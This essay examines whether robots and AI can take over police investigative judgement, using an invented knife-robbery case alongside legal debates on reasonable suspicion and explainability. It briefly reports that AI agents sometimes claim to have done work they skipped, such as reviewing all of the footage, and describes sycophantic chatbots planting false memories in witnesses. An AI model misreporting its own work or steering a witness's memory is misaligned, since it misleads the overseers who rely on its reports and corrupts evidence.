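# Robotic policing and human judgement in criminal investigation

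## What criminal investigators decide, and how much of it machines now do

In a criminal investigation, police establish whether someone has committed an offence, who did it, and whether the evidence justifies a charge. Much of this work is physical or clerical, such as taping off a street, collecting camera footage or typing statements. The rest is investigative judgement, which means deciding which explanations of a crime to consider, which leads to follow, whom to suspect and what the evidence shows. Robotic policing, or automated policing, is police work in which a physical robot or software makes or carries out decisions that an officer used to make. Police already use software to search video, match faces and draft documents, and some forces send out robots and drones. People disagree about how much further this should go, and above all about whether machines should take over investigative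 judgement.

In this debate, "Robocop" usually means a fully automated officer. Harvey (2020), in *Is Robocop now a reality?*, a public lecture on police technology, stretched the name to cover almost any automation of police work, from handling calls to predicting where crime will happen. Neither use fits the film *RoboCop* (1987) well. Its hero is a murdered policeman whose brain survives inside a machine body and who investigates his own killing. The film's fully autonomous machine is ED-209. Becher (2025), in *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*, opens a survey of real police robots with the scene in which ED-209 malfunctions during a boardroom demonstration of a routine arrest and starts shooting, although the executive playing the suspect has already dropped his gun. An officer with powerful tools has more in common with the film's hero than with ED-209, so the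 nickname tends to blur the distinction between assisted officers and autonomous machines, which is central to the argument.

### One robbery, from the first call to the charge

In an invented case, a man with a knife takes a student's phone and rucksack outside a convenience store in an English city at 9:40 on a Friday night, then rides off on a bicycle. The student calls the police from inside the store.

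The call handler makes the first decision, which is whether police will investigate and how fast. The College of Policing's *Investigation process* (2013), the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, counts call handlers as investigators. The handler finds out who, what, where and when, assesses the danger, and then sends a car, refers the report for later investigation or closes it. If a robber has a knife and may still be nearby, the handler sends a car. A phone missing from a café table might get a desk-based enquiry or no investigation. Police have lawful discretion over whether and how to act, and the College wants them to consider the impact on the victim as well as the seriousness and complexity of the offence. Its example is indecent exposure, which forces often treat as low priority although some offenders go on to commit much more serious crimes.

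A detective then has to decide what might have happened. The most obvious explanation is that a stranger saw an expensive phone and stole it. The robber could also belong to a group robbing people in several districts, or know the student and be collecting a debt. The student may also be falsely claiming that the rucksack contained a laptop to get more insurance money. The College calls such explanations hypotheses. In its example of a burglary with a fingerprint, they include a victim exaggerating the loss and a suspect having left the print innocently. Detectives look for different evidence depending on which hypotheses they consider. They would check robbery reports from neighbouring forces if they suspected a series, but would have no reason to read the student's messages unless they had thought of a debt.

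The detective must act quickly to save evidence that may soon be lost, such as footage that the shop's camera system may record over. The College calls the period just after a report, when quick action can still save such material, the "golden hour". The detective must also follow all reasonable lines of enquiry, including those that point away from a suspect. No rule defines what is reasonable. For example, forty hours of footage from passing buses might show the robber's face, but watching it would take an officer a working week. The College advises that a fair investigation "does not mean an endless investigation", which leaves the detective to decide whether to have the footage watched.

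The detective also chooses whom to interview and decides what to make of the answers. Four people at a bus stop might remember a red bicycle and a fifth a blue one. The College, which uses almost the same example with a car, tells investigators not to assume the majority is right, so someone still has to establish the colour.

The shop's footage shows a man in a grey hood wheeling a bicycle past the door four minutes before the robbery. A face search against police photographs returns several candidates, and the closest match is a 24-year-old man, here called Cole. Before police may question Cole as a suspect, they need reasonable suspicion, which means objective grounds, based on known facts, that bear on the likelihood that the offence happened and that he committed it. The match alone looks like weak grounds, because the software's score measures only how alike two faces are, and even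 a correct match would show that Cole walked past the shop, not that he robbed anyone. The case for suspicion becomes much stronger if the stolen phone last connected to the network on Cole's street, but only once someone has put the two facts together and considered what else might explain them.

Section 24 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* allows a constable to arrest someone without a warrant on reasonable grounds for suspicion, but only if the constable also has reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary for a reason listed in the Act, such as preventing injury, protecting a vulnerable person, stopping the suspect from disappearing, or allowing a prompt and effective investigation. Even then, the Act does not require an arrest. An invitation to attend the station voluntarily might be enough if Cole has a settled address and the rucksack has already turned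 up in a bin, but it might not be if the knife is probably still in the flat.

American law sets the levels differently. A brief stop there requires reasonable suspicion, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) as a lower level than probable cause. In that case a deputy ran a number plate through a database, which showed that the owner's driving licence had been revoked. The deputy inferred that the owner was driving and stopped the vehicle. The Court found the stop reasonable because the deputy had no information against that inference. Arrests and search warrants need probable cause, as Police Magazine's *Probable Cause and Reasonable Suspicion* explains. For searches, the Court defined it in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place, which a magistrate judges by common sense from all the circumstances. The Court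 attached no number to that phrase, so a machine's percentage cannot simply stand in for the magistrate's decision.

Cole says in interview that he bought cigarettes and went to his sister's, and his sister says the same. Under the College's guidance, support from a close relative may be less reliable than support from an independent source, so the detective has a new lead to follow, perhaps a travel card or a doorbell camera, which may clear Cole.

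If it does not, the detective prepares a file. Police charge suspects themselves in less serious cases, but a knife robbery goes to the Crown Prosecution Service. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, describe the prosecutor's two-part test: there must be enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and a prosecution must be in the public interest, given factors such as the seriousness of the crime and the suspect's age and maturity. The prosecutor decides largely from material that the detective chose to gather and submit.

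The detective also has a duty to the defence. Disclosure means giving the defence material that might reasonably help its case or weaken the prosecution's. The account of the witness who remembered a blue bicycle clearly qualifies if Cole's is red, and the other faces the search returned probably do too. The police must record and keep all relevant material, including what they do not intend to use, and list it for the prosecutor. Disclosure is one of the harder judgements in the case because a detective who believes Cole is guilty has to recognise what an advocate who believes the opposite would want to see.

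Throughout the investigation, the detective records each important choice and the reasons for it. The College of Policing's *Managing effective investigations* (2013) calls for an auditable record in every case, usually the crime report for common offences and a policy file or decision log for serious or complex ones. *Case decision logs*, archived British government guidance, adds that the justification must rest on the information available at the time. An entry might read: "23.10, face search returns Cole. Not arresting yet. Match places him near the shop only. Requesting phone location." A reviewer or Cole's lawyer can later test that reasoning. If a machine had made the choice, they could do so only if the entry explained why the detective accepted its answer.

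### Three degrees of automation

A machine can play a larger or smaller part in any of these decisions. It *informs* when it supplies material, such as a transcript of the student's interview, and leaves the conclusion to the detective. It *proposes* when it produces an answer, such as a name, a risk level or a finished statement, which a person then confirms or rejects. It *decides* when its output takes effect on someone without meaningful human involvement, which is called a solely automated decision.

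How much of a decision is automated depends on how investigators use a tool as much as on the tool itself. When the face search returned Cole as a possible match, the detective looked for more evidence. An officer who drove straight to Cole's flat would have confirmed the match in name only. The difference matters because face searches sometimes return the wrong person and drafting tools sometimes produce false details.

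Tools that only provide information also determine some things by what they leave out. A detective who searches the bus footage for "person on a bicycle" sees only the frames the search returns. Calder and colleagues discuss this search and accept that it may miss relevant frames. They also give the best defence of it, which is that with enough footage the alternative is several weeks of viewing, and in practice nobody would do it. This argument is strong for a stolen phone but weaker for more serious offences, where a force could find the officers to watch the footage.

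### Software in use in England and Wales

Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic count of police software in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*. They searched public sources, interviewed people in policing, law and industry, and found 58 tools that learn from data. A third were in regular use and 38% had been through trials; the rest were experimental or of unknown status. Outside companies developed 57% of the 58 tools. The table gives the number of tools at each stage of the justice system, and many are counted at more than one stage.

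| Stage | Tools | Deployed | Trialled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community policing and offender management | 44 | 14 | 17 |
| Intelligence | 37 | 11 | 15 |
| Investigation | 43 | 12 | 19 |
| Charging or alternative disposal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Trial or guilty plea | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentencing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prison and parole | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Probation | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The number of tools drops steeply between investigation and charging, and Taka and colleagues suggest that this may reflect greater caution close to the formal decisions. That is plausible, but the counts are uncertain. The interviews reached officers in only seven of the 43 territorial forces, and some people declined to take part, so there are probably more than 58 tools. The researchers also sometimes had to infer the stage at which police use a tool, and a tool used during the investigation can shape the charge without appearing in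 the charging row.

Of the 43 investigation tools, 33 analyse material by classifying, matching or transcribing it. In Cole's case, they include the face search and the software that transcribes interviews. Software can also go through the contents of a seized phone. Harvey described systems that scan confiscated devices, summarise their contents and sort the images, which spares officers in child abuse cases from viewing a great deal of the material. Most of these tools inform investigators, but face matching proposes a person. So does live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

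Risk-scoring tools also propose decisions. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool, an early British example, used 34 pieces of information to predict reoffending and help choose candidates for a programme called Checkpoint. According to Harvey, 29 came from the person's offending history, and the others were age, gender, two versions of the home postcode and a count of police intelligence reports. On the 2025 map, tools that predict an individual's risk are mainly in prisons and probation, while police at the earlier stages have software that predicts where crime will cluster. None of these tools would have found Cole, but an individual risk score could affect what happens to him later.

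The newest group of tools uses large language models, AI systems trained on text that write answers, summaries and reports. Thirteen of the investigation tools on the map generate text, and Taka and colleagues found strong and growing interest in them among the people they interviewed. Calder and colleagues list 15 police tasks that such models could do within about five years, many of them already on trial. For the robbery, a model could translate a witness's account, suggest questions for the student, turn the interview into a chronological statement, identify where the statements corroborate one another, and list the elements of robbery that the evidence does not yet cover. This last task comes close to investigative judgement, since listing the gaps also identifies what to do next.

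Hertfordshire Constabulary has tried ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements. It saved work but also created some, because officers had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement. If a model adds a detail to a student's statement that the student never mentioned, and an officer deletes it, Calder and colleagues would still want the faulty draft listed among the unused material, where the defence could use it to cast doubt on the student.

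A model can also write the case summary that goes to the prosecutor before the charging decision, though the person who signs it formally has the final say. If a defendant such as Cole pleads guilty, the summary forms the basis of the prosecution. There is then no trial at which witnesses give evidence and a lawyer questions the wording, so an error in the summary could go uncorrected until sentencing.

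### Robots and drones

Physical robots get more attention than this software but have less to do with a detective's decisions. *Regulating Police Robots*, a 2023 survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, places them on a range of autonomy. At one end, an operator steers the robot remotely, as with most bomb-disposal robots. Further along, the operator sends it to a location, watches its progress and can override it. At the far end, it patrols without supervision. The range covers how independently a robot carries out a task, but not what it may decide about a person.

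New York's police use a remote-controlled robot, the PackBot 525, for bomb disposal and chemical hazards. They use a four-legged robot, Digidog, to examine suspicious packages and give officers a live view of a dangerous scene. Drones do a similar job from the air. Chula Vista, California, began launching them from the roof of its police headquarters in 2018 to respond to emergency calls, and by 2023 they had responded to more than 16,000 calls. A person controls the drone and passes on what it shows. A drone over the convenience store might have followed the bicycle home and given the detective an address instead of a face match.

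Patrol robots need less steering. Becher describes the K5, a wheeled robot from the American company Knightscope that can patrol alone for up to 24 hours, read number plates and flag unusual activity to a command centre. Singapore's Xavier finds its own way through crowds, looks for people smoking or parking where they should not, and alerts officers, who can step in. In Shenzhen, a humanoid robot greets pedestrians and guides tourists. Dubai's police have a robot named Robocop, with a touchscreen on its chest for reporting crimes, and plan to make robots a quarter of the force by 2030. The robot in Becher's survey most like ED-209 is the RT-G, a rolling sphere that tracks suspects by face recognition and carries nets and tear gas. Police in Dallas used a robot to kill a gunman in 2016, but people made that decision.

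In August 2025, police robots were far from making autonomous decisions about suspects. Several could choose their own route and pick out a face or someone smoking where it was banned, but Becher describes none that weighs evidence against a person or decides on an arrest or a charge. Troy McCanna, a former FBI agent who is now chief security officer at a robot company, told Becher that robots "are never a replacement for human judgment". Suppliers have a commercial interest in reassuring nervous customers, but his claim was true of the robots on sale at the time.

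## The argument that a machine cannot do an investigator's work

Some critics of police robots go further than McCanna and argue that a machine will never have the abilities the job requires. Police work, they say, depends on understanding open-ended human situations, in which nobody can list beforehand everything that might matter. Machines do not understand such situations, so they conclude that a machine cannot fill an officer's role, even if it can do some of an officer's tasks.

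*Kansas v. Glover*, the American case about the revoked licence, shows what "open-ended" means. The Supreme Court added that the deputy's inference might fail if, for example, the officer knew that the owner was in his mid-sixties and could see that the driver was in her mid-twenties. A programmer could easily add a check for age, but would then need others for owners who are in hospital and cars that changed owners last week, and the list would never be finished. An officer does not need the list, because people usually recognise a relevant fact when they come across it.

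Many police tasks, such as typing up an interview or reading a number plate, have a right answer that barely depends on circumstances. According to *Robocops* (2016), a report by the British think tank the Police Foundation, each of the remaining tasks needs at least one of four abilities: making sense of highly unstructured information, reacting physically to sudden events, relating to people emotionally, and making moral judgements.

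Some items on the list have held up better than others. Software that finds a cyclist in forty hours of bus footage is already making some sense of unstructured information, and machines may soon have physical agility too. Elliott, in *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say*, reports a forecast by Ivan Sun, a criminologist at the University of Delaware, that humanoid robots will be on full patrol in China within three to five years and in Britain soon after. Sun says a robot could chase a robber for five miles without tiring and tell from 100 metres away whether the robber had a weapon. Humanoid robots in China already issue fines to drivers who jump red lights. But the forecast is mostly about catching people, and a robot that caught the cyclist outside the convenience store would still have to establish whether he was the robber.

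Much therefore depends on what it means to understand a situation. It could mean knowing from experience what it is like to be frightened or to cover for a brother. Machines probably lack that experience, but that does not mean they would do the work badly, just as a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can still diagnose one. Understanding could also mean responding sensibly to circumstances that nobody prepared for. An investigator certainly needs that ability, but whether machines have it has to be tested, and the answer can change from year to year.

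### What a detective's skill consists of

Tong and Bowling (2006), in *Art, Craft and Science of Detective Work*, describe three views of the job. Those who see it as an art emphasise intuition about where the solution lies. Those who see it as a craft emphasise knowledge gained from experience, such as how suspects, victims and colleagues behave and how to handle them. Those who see it as a science emphasise methods that can be taught and tested, such as managing a crime scene or structuring an interview.

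The scientific part of an investigator's work is the easiest to hand to a machine because its methods are already written down. Intuition, the usual example of what machines lack, is weaker support for the argument than it seems. Detectives remember the hunches that solved murders and tend to forget the ones that wasted a week, so hunches are poor evidence of skill until someone counts both the successes and the failures.

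Craft is a bigger obstacle. A detective who has worked the same district for ten years may know that a certain shopkeeper buys stolen phones, and that he talks only when the shop is empty. A language model cannot learn this unless someone records it, and officers have good reasons not to record everything they know about the people who talk to them.

In *Investigating Murder*, a study of British homicide detectives, Innes (2003) describes much of the job as work on information. Detectives collect fragments, decide which of them matter, and build an account of who did what that will stand up in court. Innes also separates "self-solvers", in which the suspect is obvious almost from the start, from "whodunits". If a man rings the police to say that he has killed his wife, there are few explanations to consider, and most of the effort goes into assembling the proof. The claim that police work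 depends on handling open-ended situations applies much less well to that case than to an unidentified body in a canal. Automating only the self-solvers would be difficult, however, because nobody can be certain at the outset which kind a case is; the husband who confesses, for example, may be protecting his son.

### Explaining the facts and noticing what is missing

Detectives reason backwards from the facts to possible explanations, which philosophers call abduction. In the convenience store robbery, the possible explanations were an opportunist, a group working several districts, a debt and a false insurance claim. A current language model can produce that list in seconds, and might well add one that the detective had missed, such as a robber who mistook the student for someone else. By late 2026 the strongest models had also solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to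 solve for decades. These results make it hard to maintain that machines can only repeat what people have already worked out.

In mathematics, though, a computer can check a proof line by line, so a system can try many ideas and keep the one that works. A detective has no such check for the theory that the student owed somebody money, and has to test it by reading messages and talking to friends. A small team that spends two days on the debt cannot spend them on the neighbouring forces' robbery reports. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that a model can think of explanations, but much weaker evidence that it can choose which of them to investigate.

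The model also depends on what people give it. Suppose the student hesitated before saying what was in the rucksack. The officer who was there might start to wonder about the insurance claim, but a model that received only the typed statement would have no record of the hesitation. This is a problem of access to information more than of understanding, and body-worn cameras could reduce it.

Gaps in the evidence raise similar difficulties. If Cole's own phone normally connects to the network every few minutes but did not connect between 9:30 and 10:15 that night, software can easily flag the gap by comparing that Friday with other Fridays. It can also check witness statements against the legal elements of robbery, a use that Calder and colleagues foresee. In both cases somebody can say in advance what ought to be there, and a gap is harder to detect when nobody can. Cole's sister might confirm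 his story without once asking what he is supposed to have done, and an experienced interviewer might suspect that she already knew. A good language model could detect the missing question in a full transcript, but not if the officer's note said only "sister confirms".

A report that nothing was found is useful only if someone really searched. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own, might go through a few hours of the bus footage and report that it had watched all forty hours. Agents do take shortcuts of this general kind. Tired officers skip footage too, so this risk alone does not make the machine the worse searcher. But a force that accepted its agent's reports without checking them could fill its case files with records of searches that were never done.

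### Interviewing witnesses

Building rapport is the ability that people most readily call human. A frightened witness has to trust the interviewer enough to describe what happened, including the embarrassing parts. Machines are already very good at persuasion, which is a similar skill. In experiments, language models have matched or beaten people at changing someone's mind.

Being persuasive does not necessarily make AI a good interviewer. A persuader tries to change what someone thinks or does, but an interviewer tries not to alter the witness's memory, because that memory is the evidence and anything the interviewer adds damages it. The ability to influence people without their noticing would therefore be especially undesirable in anyone or anything interviewing the student.

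*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched security footage of an armed robbery at a shop. One group then answered questions in a written survey, one answered them from a chatbot with a fixed script, one talked to a chatbot running on a language model, and a control group had no interview. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. For instance, one implied that the robbers had arrived by car, when they had come on foot. On the researchers' instructions, the language-model chatbot also agreed with people's answers and elaborated on them.

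People who talked to that chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey. The chatbot misled them on 36.4% of the relevant answers. A week later they had just as many false memories, and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

The experiment shows that leading questions do more harm when a chatty, encouraging interviewer asks them than when a form does. Models in ordinary use have often been chatty and encouraging without being told to be. But the model in the experiment was instructed to agree, and a human officer who asked leading questions and then praised the answers would probably plant false memories too. The experiment had no such officer for comparison, so it does not show that machines interview worse than people.

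Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, found something similar with written material. Their 180 participants read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading summary produced false memories, but a misleading chatbot produced significantly more.

Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones may do better with good instructions. British police training has for decades taught interviewers to let a witness give a free account before asking open questions, and a machine could follow that method patiently at any hour. With bad instructions, however, a more capable model could easily do worse, since it would be more persuasive. The result depends on how the force sets up the interview and whether anyone tests the machine on real memories before using it with witnesses.

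Human interviewers are poor at spotting lies, which weakens the argument that detectives can read people in a way no machine could. A stronger argument for human investigators is that some witnesses may refuse to tell a machine about a traumatic experience, leaving the police without their account.

### Applying broad legal standards

Speeding looks like the easiest offence to police automatically. It is a strict liability offence, which means, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre explains, that the driver's reasons make no difference to liability. A program seems to need only the driver's speed and the speed limit.

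Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013), in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, tested whether enforcing a speed limit is simple to automate. They used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, whom Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, describes as computer science students. Each programmer independently wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. One group had instructions to enforce the letter of the law, another had instructions to enforce its intent, and a third worked from a specification that had been through legal review. For the same drive, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

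The programmers had to answer questions that a speed limit leaves open. The researchers list several in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), including whether consecutive readings over the limit count as one offence or many, and whether a longer spell of speeding deserves a heavier penalty. A police officer with a speed gun rarely faces these questions, because the gun gives one reading and the officer writes one ticket or lets the driver go. The reviewed specification reduced the disagreement but did not end it.

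The disagreement in this experiment was between human beings, so I don't think it proves that law is too subtle for machines, though people often take it as proof.

It does show that somebody has to settle the open questions. An officer settles them one driver at a time and can make exceptions, while a programmer settles them once for every driver, perhaps without realising that they were open.

The experiment also predates language models. In 2013 a programmer had to answer every question before the software ran, whereas a current model can apply the wording of a legal standard to the facts of a case and give reasons for its answer. It could explain why the face match alone is weak ground for suspecting Cole, and why the phone's last location strengthens the case against him. That removes a real obstacle, but "reasonable" still has no agreed threshold. If a police force lets a model apply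 the word, the model's training and instructions will determine how much suspicion is enough.

The use of force is a much harder case. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) allow officers to use force only when other means would not work (the requirement of necessity), and only in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the aim. They allow firearms only against grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are not enough.

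Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, asks how an engineer could build these rules into a robot, and calls this the "deadly design problem". Recognising a gesture such as raised hands might be feasible, but the rest of the task is harder. Asaro (2017), in *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, says that identifying a threat requires both a physical model of the scene and a psychological model of the person's intentions. For example, someone reaching towards a pocket may be going for a gun or for the identity card the officer has just asked for, and a man who ignores a shouted order may be dangerous or deaf.

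To judge whether force is necessary, the robot would also have to predict what would happen if it did something else, such as whether a man with a knife would put it down if the robot backed away and kept talking. To judge whether force is proportionate, it would have to compare the harm it is about to do with the harm it expects to prevent, and both are guesses about the next few seconds. Asaro concludes that robots should not use force autonomously, and calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people.

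Asaro observes that police officers mostly use lethal force to defend themselves, and a robot has no life to defend. This makes the problem smaller, because a robot can stand in front of a man with a knife and wait. The problem is just as hard when the man is threatening somebody else, because that person may die while the robot waits.

Asaro's argument applies only partly to investigation. Detectives also need to judge intention, since they must often decide whether someone acted dishonestly or made a mistake. The time pressure mostly does not carry over. A detective who misreads Cole can correct the error later if somebody looks again, whereas nobody can take back a shot. The argument is therefore strong against armed robots but only moderately strong against software that helps to decide whom to suspect.

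### "Cannot ever" and "cannot yet"

So far the difficulties have been practical ones, which better machines or better records might remove. The claim that machines can *never* do the work needs a deeper reason. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, offer one in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, calls the book formidable and its master argument original. In outline, it runs as follows:

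1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model of the system that produces such intelligence.
2. That system, the human brain, is a complex system.
3. Nobody can construct a complete mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Engineers therefore cannot build the machine.

If this argument is right, it rules out a robot detective and much else. The weak point is its first step. Engineers built today's language models by training large networks on text and other data and then finding out what the networks could do, without starting from a model of the brain. Nor does useful performance require a complete model. Weather forecasts are useful even though forecasters have no complete model of the atmosphere.

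Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained system learns from the past, while human life keeps producing situations unlike any in the data, so the system will sooner or later meet a case its training has not prepared it for. This is a fair warning about policing, where offenders change their methods because the old ones stopped working. But detectives also learn from the past, and new kinds of fraud regularly fool them. The reply shows that a machine will make mistakes in unfamiliar cases. It could still match a detective unless it must always make more mistakes than one, and the argument from complexity does not show that it must.

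The "cannot yet" version of the argument is stronger, although it covers less than it did in 2016. Machines can now propose explanations, compare long statements and apply a legal test to a set of facts. They still depend on people to record what happened in the room, and they can contaminate a witness's memory if someone sets them up badly. Some report work they have not done. The largest uncertainty is how well they choose between leads, because nobody knows the right answer in a live case. The 2025 map of police software in England and Wales showed no tool for charging decisions in regular use, so there is also little experience to draw on.

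A police force could test this version of the claim by giving a machine and a team of detectives the same closed cases, releasing the material in the order it originally arrived, and comparing the leads each chose with what later turned out to be true. The cases would have to include wrongful convictions, or the machine would score well simply by agreeing with the original investigators. The test would still miss everything that never reached the file, so the force would need to follow it with a test on live cases in which the machine's choices did not affect the investigation.

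A good result would settle whether the machine can do an investigator's tasks, but the original argument was that it cannot fill the role, which can involve more than tasks. *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (Miller, 2025) examines whether robots can hold institutional roles alongside people at all. The law gives constables powers of arrest, and a constable must be ready to explain in court why he or she used them. Parliament could give those powers to a machine that performed badly, or withhold them from one that outperformed every detective.

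## The argument that people should decide even if machines judge better

Some lawyers and philosophers would withhold police powers even from a machine that outperformed every detective. They avoid basing their case on the machine's mistakes, because that case would weaken as the machine improved. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, an article on American search law, warns that if accuracy is all that matters, it may soon make more sense for machines to supervise people. The arguments that would still apply to a more accurate machine are that police owe people an explanation, that whoever judges others should be open to judgement too, that perfect enforcement would be oppressive, and that someone must answer for mistakes.

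### Reasons that a judge can examine

Brennan-Marquez imagines a device called the Contraband Detector, which predicts which homes contain illegal weapons. Early versions were right 30% of the time. After more training, about 80% of the homes it flags contain such weapons. The device combines more than a hundred pieces of data but displays only an address. When it displays the address of a flat on Court Street in New York, the police ask a judge for a warrant, with the device's success rate as their only evidence.

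An 80% chance seems ample for probable cause, but Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Police may search a home only if they can explain why the facts point to a crime.
2. A judge must be able to compare that explanation with the best innocent one, and to check that it respects other things the law protects, such as freedom of religion.
3. An address and a success rate give the judge nothing to compare or check.
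4. A success rate alone therefore cannot justify a search, however high it is.

The argument depends on a distinction between probable and plausible claims. A claim is probable if it is likely to be true, and plausible, in Brennan-Marquez's sense, if it explains the known facts well compared with the alternatives. The two usually go together, but not always. Suppose that 80% of homes using ten times the average amount of electricity have turned out to be drug factories. Another home that uses that much is probably a drug factory too, but nobody can tell from the electricity bill alone whether it is one or the home of a keen cook or someone running a computer server.

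Brennan-Marquez finds the same distinction in U.S. Supreme Court decisions. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern because they suspected the bartender of dealing heroin. They also searched the customers, and found heroin on one man. The Court ruled against the police, who had known nothing about the man except that he was there. Brennan-Marquez argues that a study showing that 51% of the tavern's afternoon customers were involved with drugs would not have changed the result. That is a guess, since the police had no such study, and the Court may simply have thought that being in the tavern was unreliable evidence of involvement with drugs.

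The Court accepted the suspicion in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989). A man had spent 20 hours flying between Honolulu and Miami for a 48-hour stay. He had paid $2,100 in $20 bills, checked no luggage, looked nervous and apparently used a false name. Each fact had a possible innocent explanation, but drug trafficking explained them all, and nothing else obviously did. Brennan-Marquez suggests that the innocent explanation might have been more convincing if Miami had been hosting the Super Bowl that weekend.

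Courts also accept evidence from radar guns and drug dogs, though neither can give reasons for its result. Brennan-Marquez replies that an officer is there when the gun or dog gives its signal and can notice reasons to distrust it. A federal court in Arkansas, for example, rejected a well-trained dog's alert, mostly because of the sweltering heat and the unfamiliar situation. The Contraband Detector uses records about a flat that officers don't need to have visited, so nobody is there to notice if something is wrong.

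Explanations would be useful even if the device were never wrong. It might have learned that members of a certain political group are more likely to own illegal weapons. Even if the pattern were real, a judge would need to know that the police were choosing homes by political membership. The success rate also doesn't show whom the police are pursuing. A device trained on people who refuse to register guns on principle would find more of them, and one trained on street crime would find more armed robbers, but both could be right 80% of the time.

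Greater accuracy could give the police more arbitrary power. If the device flags 1,000 homes in New York, of which 800 contain illegal weapons, the police will probably not search them all. They will choose which to search, and a judge who accepts the device's success rate as sufficient grounds for a warrant must approve whichever homes they pick. An officer with a grudge against one of the 1,000 households could then get a warrant to search that home.

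Brennan-Marquez also considers the person whose home the police search. In one example, officers ransack a woman's flat and find nothing. If they later explain that they suspected a gambling den in the building, that her flat was conveniently near the back door, and that neighbours had reported a stream of visitors, she can identify the mistake: she had been on holiday, and her brother had been throwing parties. She can't do so if they tell her only that a device flagged the flat and that nobody in the department knows why. Brennan-Marquez concedes that she might prefer the device anyway if the police in her area often use explanations as a pretext.

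Officers can easily give an explanation with nothing behind it. When a federal court examined New York's stop-and-frisk programme in 2013, 36% of the officers' forms failed to identify a suspected crime, and the reasons they ticked most often were "furtive movements" and "high crime area". Software that drafts an officer's reasons could make empty explanations more fluent. Even so, the duty to give reasons in New York left a record that helped the judge to condemn the programme, and a success rate would not have provided comparable evidence.

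Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, takes a similar position. In Berman's example, an officer stops a car that rolled through a stoplight and checks its number plate. A model known to be 80% accurate predicts that the car is carrying drugs. The officer searches the boot and finds them. Berman argues that the prediction did not justify the search, and that a prediction from a 99% accurate model would not have justified it either. Accuracy is necessary, but the requirement to suspect a particular individual also protects dignity, autonomy and fair procedure.

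The concern about autonomy is clearest in the use of risk scores for sentencing and parole. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, notes that a person's score can rise because of parental neglect, domestic violence or the crimes of relatives, and argues that such tools may treat people as predestined to offend. A driver would have the same complaint if the model flagged his car because of his cousins' convictions. He would have much less reason to complain if it flagged the car because he had chosen to drive to a port and back on four nights in one week. Respect for autonomy is therefore a strong reason to exclude some kinds of data, but a weaker reason to reject predictions altogether.

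Berman's position could also lead police to search more innocent drivers. If police searched 100 cars that the model flagged, they would find drugs in about 80 and search about 20 innocent people. If searches based on an officer's own reasons succeed half the time, police would have to search 160 cars to find drugs in 80, and the other 80 drivers would be innocent. Berman could reply that a search based only on a statistic wrongs a person in a way that a reasonable mistake does not, though this might not reassure the 60 additional innocent drivers.

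Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, objects that the Contraband Detector could not exist. Brennan-Marquez describes it as using more than a hundred pieces of data but working without context. In a real model, the data are the context, and the estimate changes when the data change. If the model distinguishes flats from houses, its 80% estimate will change when the police enter a flat number. A model trained on enough cases would also account for innocent reasons for a high electricity bill. If it had data that separated cooks from drug makers, its estimate would already reflect the difference.

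Selbst adds that people can learn a lot about a model without fully understanding it. Engineers can say where the training data came from. Testers can change only one input, such as a suspect's race, and see whether the output changes, although they must account for other inputs that tend to correlate with race.

Selbst argues that a demand for an explanation makes sense only as an answer to a particular question. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. He did, but the Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because nothing showed that the caller was reliable. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the Court accepted an anonymous tip that the police had partly confirmed. The Court did not ask for a full account of how the caller knew in either case. A court could likewise ask whether a machine has predicted reliably and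 whether outsiders can audit it.

Selbst even thinks the Court in *Sokolow* added up facts that each made trafficking more likely, without asking why they worked together. But Selbst still wants a judge, because a model may lack a fact that any person would think of, such as the date of the Super Bowl. The judge would need to know what the model had already considered, to avoid counting the Super Bowl twice. Both writers would keep a judge, but only Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge must be able to follow how the machine reached its answer.

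*Plausible Cause* provides a basis for a reply. Selbst's tests work when somebody knows what to test for, but Brennan-Marquez argues that nobody can be sure in advance which values a case will involve. A tester would probably check the Contraband Detector for racial bias, but might not think to check whether it tends to select the homes of people who have complained about the police. A judge who read that the occupant had made three complaints would notice the problem immediately. This is a good argument for giving judges the facts behind each search, but it does not show that they need to understand the whole model.

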